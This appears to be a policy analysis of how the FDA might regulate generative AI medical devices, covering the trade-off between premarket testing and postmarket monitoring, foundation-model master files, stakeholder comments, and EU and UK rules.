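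*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) argues that the FDA hasn't addressed how to write design requirements for a product whose answers vary. Manufacturers normally derive pass marks from these requirements. Before setting a pass mark for a discharge-summary tool, for example, the company would have to decide whether leaving out a normal blood test is an error or good editing.

The FDA describes three ways to monitor a model after release. The company could periodically repeat the original benchmarks and compare the results with the original pass marks, and it could monitor for drift. Independent clinicians could review samples of real inputs and outputs. How often to do any of this is still undecided. The FDA also asks whether other AI systems could do some of the work, and how to divide the work among manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals, professional societies and standards bodies.

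**Updates by another company.** The FDA is considering a range of requirements for changes, from a note in the manufacturer's own records to authorisation before release, with change control plans as one option in between. The FDA also asks how a manufacturer should detect and assess changes that a foundation model company makes, and mentions contracts and technical controls as possible answers. Innolitics had asked the FDA in 2024 whether repeating a test every night would be enough to detect an unannounced change.

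A foundation model company could voluntarily give the FDA a confidential "master file" describing the model's design, training data, known medical failures and safeguards, and the company's commitments to announce updates. Product makers could refer to the file in their applications with the company's permission. The file wouldn't authorise the model for any medical use, so each product maker would still have to show that its device was safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

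Master files could save a small company from answering questions about a model it didn't build. But the FDA acknowledges that model companies have limited incentive to disclose information about their models. Because the file is confidential, hospitals wouldn't see it, and the product maker might not either. Hospitals would still need another way to learn about updates.

The FDA doesn't propose separate rules for agentic systems, and notes that some aren't medical devices. It asks whether they need extra checks because they use other software and leave fewer opportunities for human review. One of its suggested benchmarks is whether a system stops for a person's approval before taking an action that can't be undone.

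Experts disagree about how much of this would need new law. Lenz thinks the tests before release fit existing procedures but the monitoring ideas may need new powers. Under the current quality rules, design changes trigger new testing after release, but a generative product can get worse without a design change. *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past*, written by lawyers and published on Mondaq, goes further and says the approach would almost certainly require changes to the law.

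Rick Abramson, who directs the FDA's digital health centre, told STAT that the agency aims to issue formal guidance eventually, with both a broad document and narrower ones on difficult topics. That could take years. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and Covington points out that the main guidance came years after the 2021 action plan.

### Can monitoring replace some testing before approval?

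The paper's most consequential question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before release in return for more monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, argues strongly that it should. A study before release tests one version of a model on one group of patients, often months before launch. Monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted, in the version people are using. Companies also pay for monitoring later, when they have income from sales, while Innolitics argues that the cost of early studies can bankrupt a company before it sells anything.

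This argument is strongest for products that change often, because a large study of one version may soon be out of date.

The main objection is that patients bear the risk while the company collects the missing evidence. Suppose a device makes a serious error in 0.5% of outputs, a rate the FDA would reject if it knew. In a study of 3,000 cases, reviewers would expect to find 15 serious errors before the device reached any patient. In a study of 300 cases, there is a 22% chance that they would find none:

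(1 − 0.005)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.22

After launch, the device produces 10,000 outputs a month, and clinicians review a random 200 at the end of each month. On average, they would find the first serious error after about 1.6 months, by which time the device would have made about 80. One error wouldn't prove that the rate was too high, so the company would probably investigate further. If it took six more months to withdraw the device, patients would be exposed to another 300 serious errors. In this example, slow withdrawal does much more harm than slow detection.

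Regulators can take years to withdraw a drug. In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, on limited evidence and required a further trial. That trial found no benefit in 2019, but the FDA didn't withdraw approval until 2023. Software can be much quicker to switch off, although a hospital that depends on it may need time to restore the old way of working.

A manufacturer may also be less eager to find faults once it has customers to lose. Having independent clinicians review the samples would reduce this problem, but someone has to pay them. If the hospital's own staff do the reviews, part of the cost of gathering evidence shifts from the manufacturer to the hospital.

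The FDA has accepted this kind of trade in principle before. Lenz cites earlier guidance that allowed it to authorise some devices despite remaining questions about effectiveness, if data collected after release could answer them. In her experience, the agency has been reluctant to do so. But in December 2025 it announced a pilot called TEMPO, in which it can let selected makers of digital devices for chronic conditions skip premarket authorisation while they collect real-world performance data. The results could give some evidence of whether companies deliver the monitoring they promise.

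Testing before release and monitoring afterwards also support each other. The company could run every later version on the 3,000 cases in the larger study and compare the results with the original ones to check whether an update had made the product worse. With only 300 cases, it would have a much weaker baseline.

Launching a product before the larger study therefore makes most sense when a wrong output does limited harm, staff can correct it, and the company has agreed in advance on what result would require the product's withdrawal. This looks reasonable for a tool that suggests treatments for a mild rash. For software that starts stroke treatment without supervision, the larger study should come first, because even a few errors after launch could be fatal.

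### The 2025 consultation

On 30 September 2025, the FDA asked for advice on monitoring AI devices in real use, and it received more than 100 comments. Commenters disagreed mostly about whether manufacturers needed new duties and who should do the monitoring.

Device companies opposed universal requirements. AdvaMed, their largest US trade group, told the FDA that existing quality systems provide strong ways to monitor devices, and warned that duplicate rules could harm safety and innovation. It had taken the same position on generative AI after the 2024 advisory meeting, while the American College of Radiology argued that the FDA's pathways needed updating (Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*).

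AdvaMed is right that a manufacturer could review random samples within its existing quality system. But companies can satisfy much of that system by responding to complaints, so two companies could follow the same rules and learn very different amounts about their products' errors.

The Medical Device Manufacturers Association suggested that "locked" models, which don't update themselves, may not need special monitoring. But task-specific models can get worse without any update, as the ones that predicted deaths in Maryland hospitals did. Locked models therefore still need checks, though they may need them less often than models that learn every week.

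Hospitals wanted monitoring but thought vendors should be responsible for it. The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2025) asked the FDA to require monitoring that ranges from periodic retesting to continuous surveillance, depending on risk. It wanted vendors to set performance measures, define thresholds for further investigation and tell users about the results. It also asked for better incident reports, because the current form offers only broad categories such as malfunction, injury and death. The American College of Surgeons likewise wanted vendors, not surgeons, to do the monitoring.

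The AHA's reasons are partly practical. Hospitals can't see how most models work, and small rural hospitals may lack the staff to monitor them. But the AHA also asked the FDA to keep decision support and administrative tools out of the new standards. If the FDA agreed, hospitals would have to monitor many generalist products themselves or leave them unmonitored, and small hospitals would be least able to do that monitoring.

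The AHA also suggested that companies with detailed monitoring plans could file fewer 510(k) applications, which would trade some evidence before release for evidence after it. More than 96% of AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) process, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. The process limits how many medical uses one application can cover, so a versatile product may need several. The change would especially help makers of generalist models, but monitoring would then have to cover uses that had received less individual scrutiny.

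Patients asked for openness and for measures that reflect their experience. MedTech Dive quotes Andrea Downing, who leads the Light Collective, a patients' rights group. She pointed out that an AI error may show up as extra visits, unnecessary tests or confusion about a changed treatment plan. An incident report form would miss most of these. Dan Noyes, an AI strategist with a chronic illness, wanted companies to tell patients when AI influences their care and when a model changes.

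### Who took which side in 2026

The 2026 paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Provider groups again wanted technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices. They argued that the makers are best equipped to evaluate these devices (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

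That is true of the model itself, but without a hospital's data and cooperation, a maker can't easily tell that the hospital's outdated drug lists are causing wrong doses, or that its doctors have stopped reading the model's drafts. Makers could carry most of the legal responsibility, but hospitals would still have to do part of the monitoring.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports judging risk on two axes but asks for clear criteria and worked examples. The business federation worries that a small difference in where a product falls on the grid could bring much heavier duties, leading companies to design around the boundary instead of reducing the risk. It also objects to treating every product for patients as riskier. A tool that prepares questions for a patient's next appointment is much less dangerous than one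 that recommends changing a drug today.

The Chamber also opposes competency-based evaluation. It wants companies to test a device on the specific tasks it is meant to perform, because a broad claim of "competency" could suggest the software has human-like ability. The benchmark evidence gives this position some support, since models that do well on multiple-choice questions don't always write the best answers.

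Testing every task isn't realistic for a chatbot that users can ask anything, though. The FDA could combine the approaches by requiring separate tests for the most dangerous tasks and broader tests for the rest. The Chamber's list of tasks, which includes gathering information and recognising when to refer a patient, already looks much like the FDA's list of competencies.

### How the EU and the UK divide the work

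**The EU** treats more software as medical devices than the US does. Unlike US law, its device regulation does not exclude decision support that a doctor can check, so a tool that recommends treatments to doctors would usually count as a device. Manufacturers must actively collect and analyse data throughout each device's life, under a written plan. They must report serious incidents, generally within 15 days, and write regular safety reports for all but the lowest-risk devices.

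The EU AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, a category that includes many AI medical devices. The provider must monitor the system after release and can combine this with the monitoring that device law already requires. The organisation using the system, such as a hospital, must assign trained people to oversee it, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and tell the provider about risks. It must also stop using the system if a serious risk appears. US device law places few direct duties like these on hospitals.

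The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. A 2026 amendment known as the Omnibus postponed them to December 2027 and, for AI in regulated products, to August 2028. The EU's medical device regulation continues to apply in the meantime.

Since August 2025, the AI Act has also placed duties on foundation model companies. They must give technical information to businesses that build products on their general-purpose models and keep it up to date, with some exceptions for open-source models. This requirement resembles a compulsory version of the FDA's master files, although the information goes to those businesses and not to every hospital that uses their products. The makers of the most powerful models must also track and report serious incidents.

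**Great Britain** tightened its monitoring rules for device manufacturers in June 2025. Manufacturers must have a surveillance plan, collect data on devices in use and report serious incidents within 15 days. The regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), set up a national commission in September 2025 to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare.

The National Health Service (NHS) in England also has safety standards for health software, whether or not it is a medical device. One applies to manufacturers, and another requires the organisation that deploys the software to keep a log of hazards and have a qualified clinician oversee the risks. The second standard fills part of the gap that US law leaves around documentation tools. NHS England advised in 2025 that scribes using generative AI to summarise consultations are likely to count as medical devices. A scribe's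 manufacturer could therefore have legal monitoring duties in England but not in the US.

### Where the gaps are

Suppose a US hospital uses a discharge-summary tool that isn't a medical device, and an update to its foundation model doubles the number of wrong doses. The model company knows when it made the update but doesn't see the patients. The product maker could test the new version if it knew about it. Hospital pharmacists notice more wrong doses but may not know that anything changed. Device law doesn't require any of them to combine this information to find the cause.

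A contract can close some of this gap by requiring notice of updates, setting an error rate that triggers an investigation, and naming who pays for the reviews. Large health systems have more power to negotiate such terms than small hospitals do.

| Who | Duties in the United States | Duties in the EU and UK | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation model company | No device duties unless it also makes the device | In the EU, inform companies that build on its model; report serious incidents for the most powerful models | Hospitals may not hear about an update |
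| Product maker | For devices, handle complaints, report serious harm and control changes; for other products, mainly what the contract says | For devices, also collect data actively under a surveillance plan | General rules set no sample size for reviewing outputs and no error rate for withdrawal |
| Hospital | Report deaths and serious injuries linked to devices | In England, manage the risks of health software; in the EU, oversee high-risk AI once those duties apply | US hospitals have no device-law duty to monitor other AI tools, and small ones may lack the staff |
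| Regulator | Review devices and reports of harm, and act on unsafe devices | Supervise device makers; in the EU, also supervise foundation model companies | The FDA has little view of products outside device law and may need new powers for continuing oversight |
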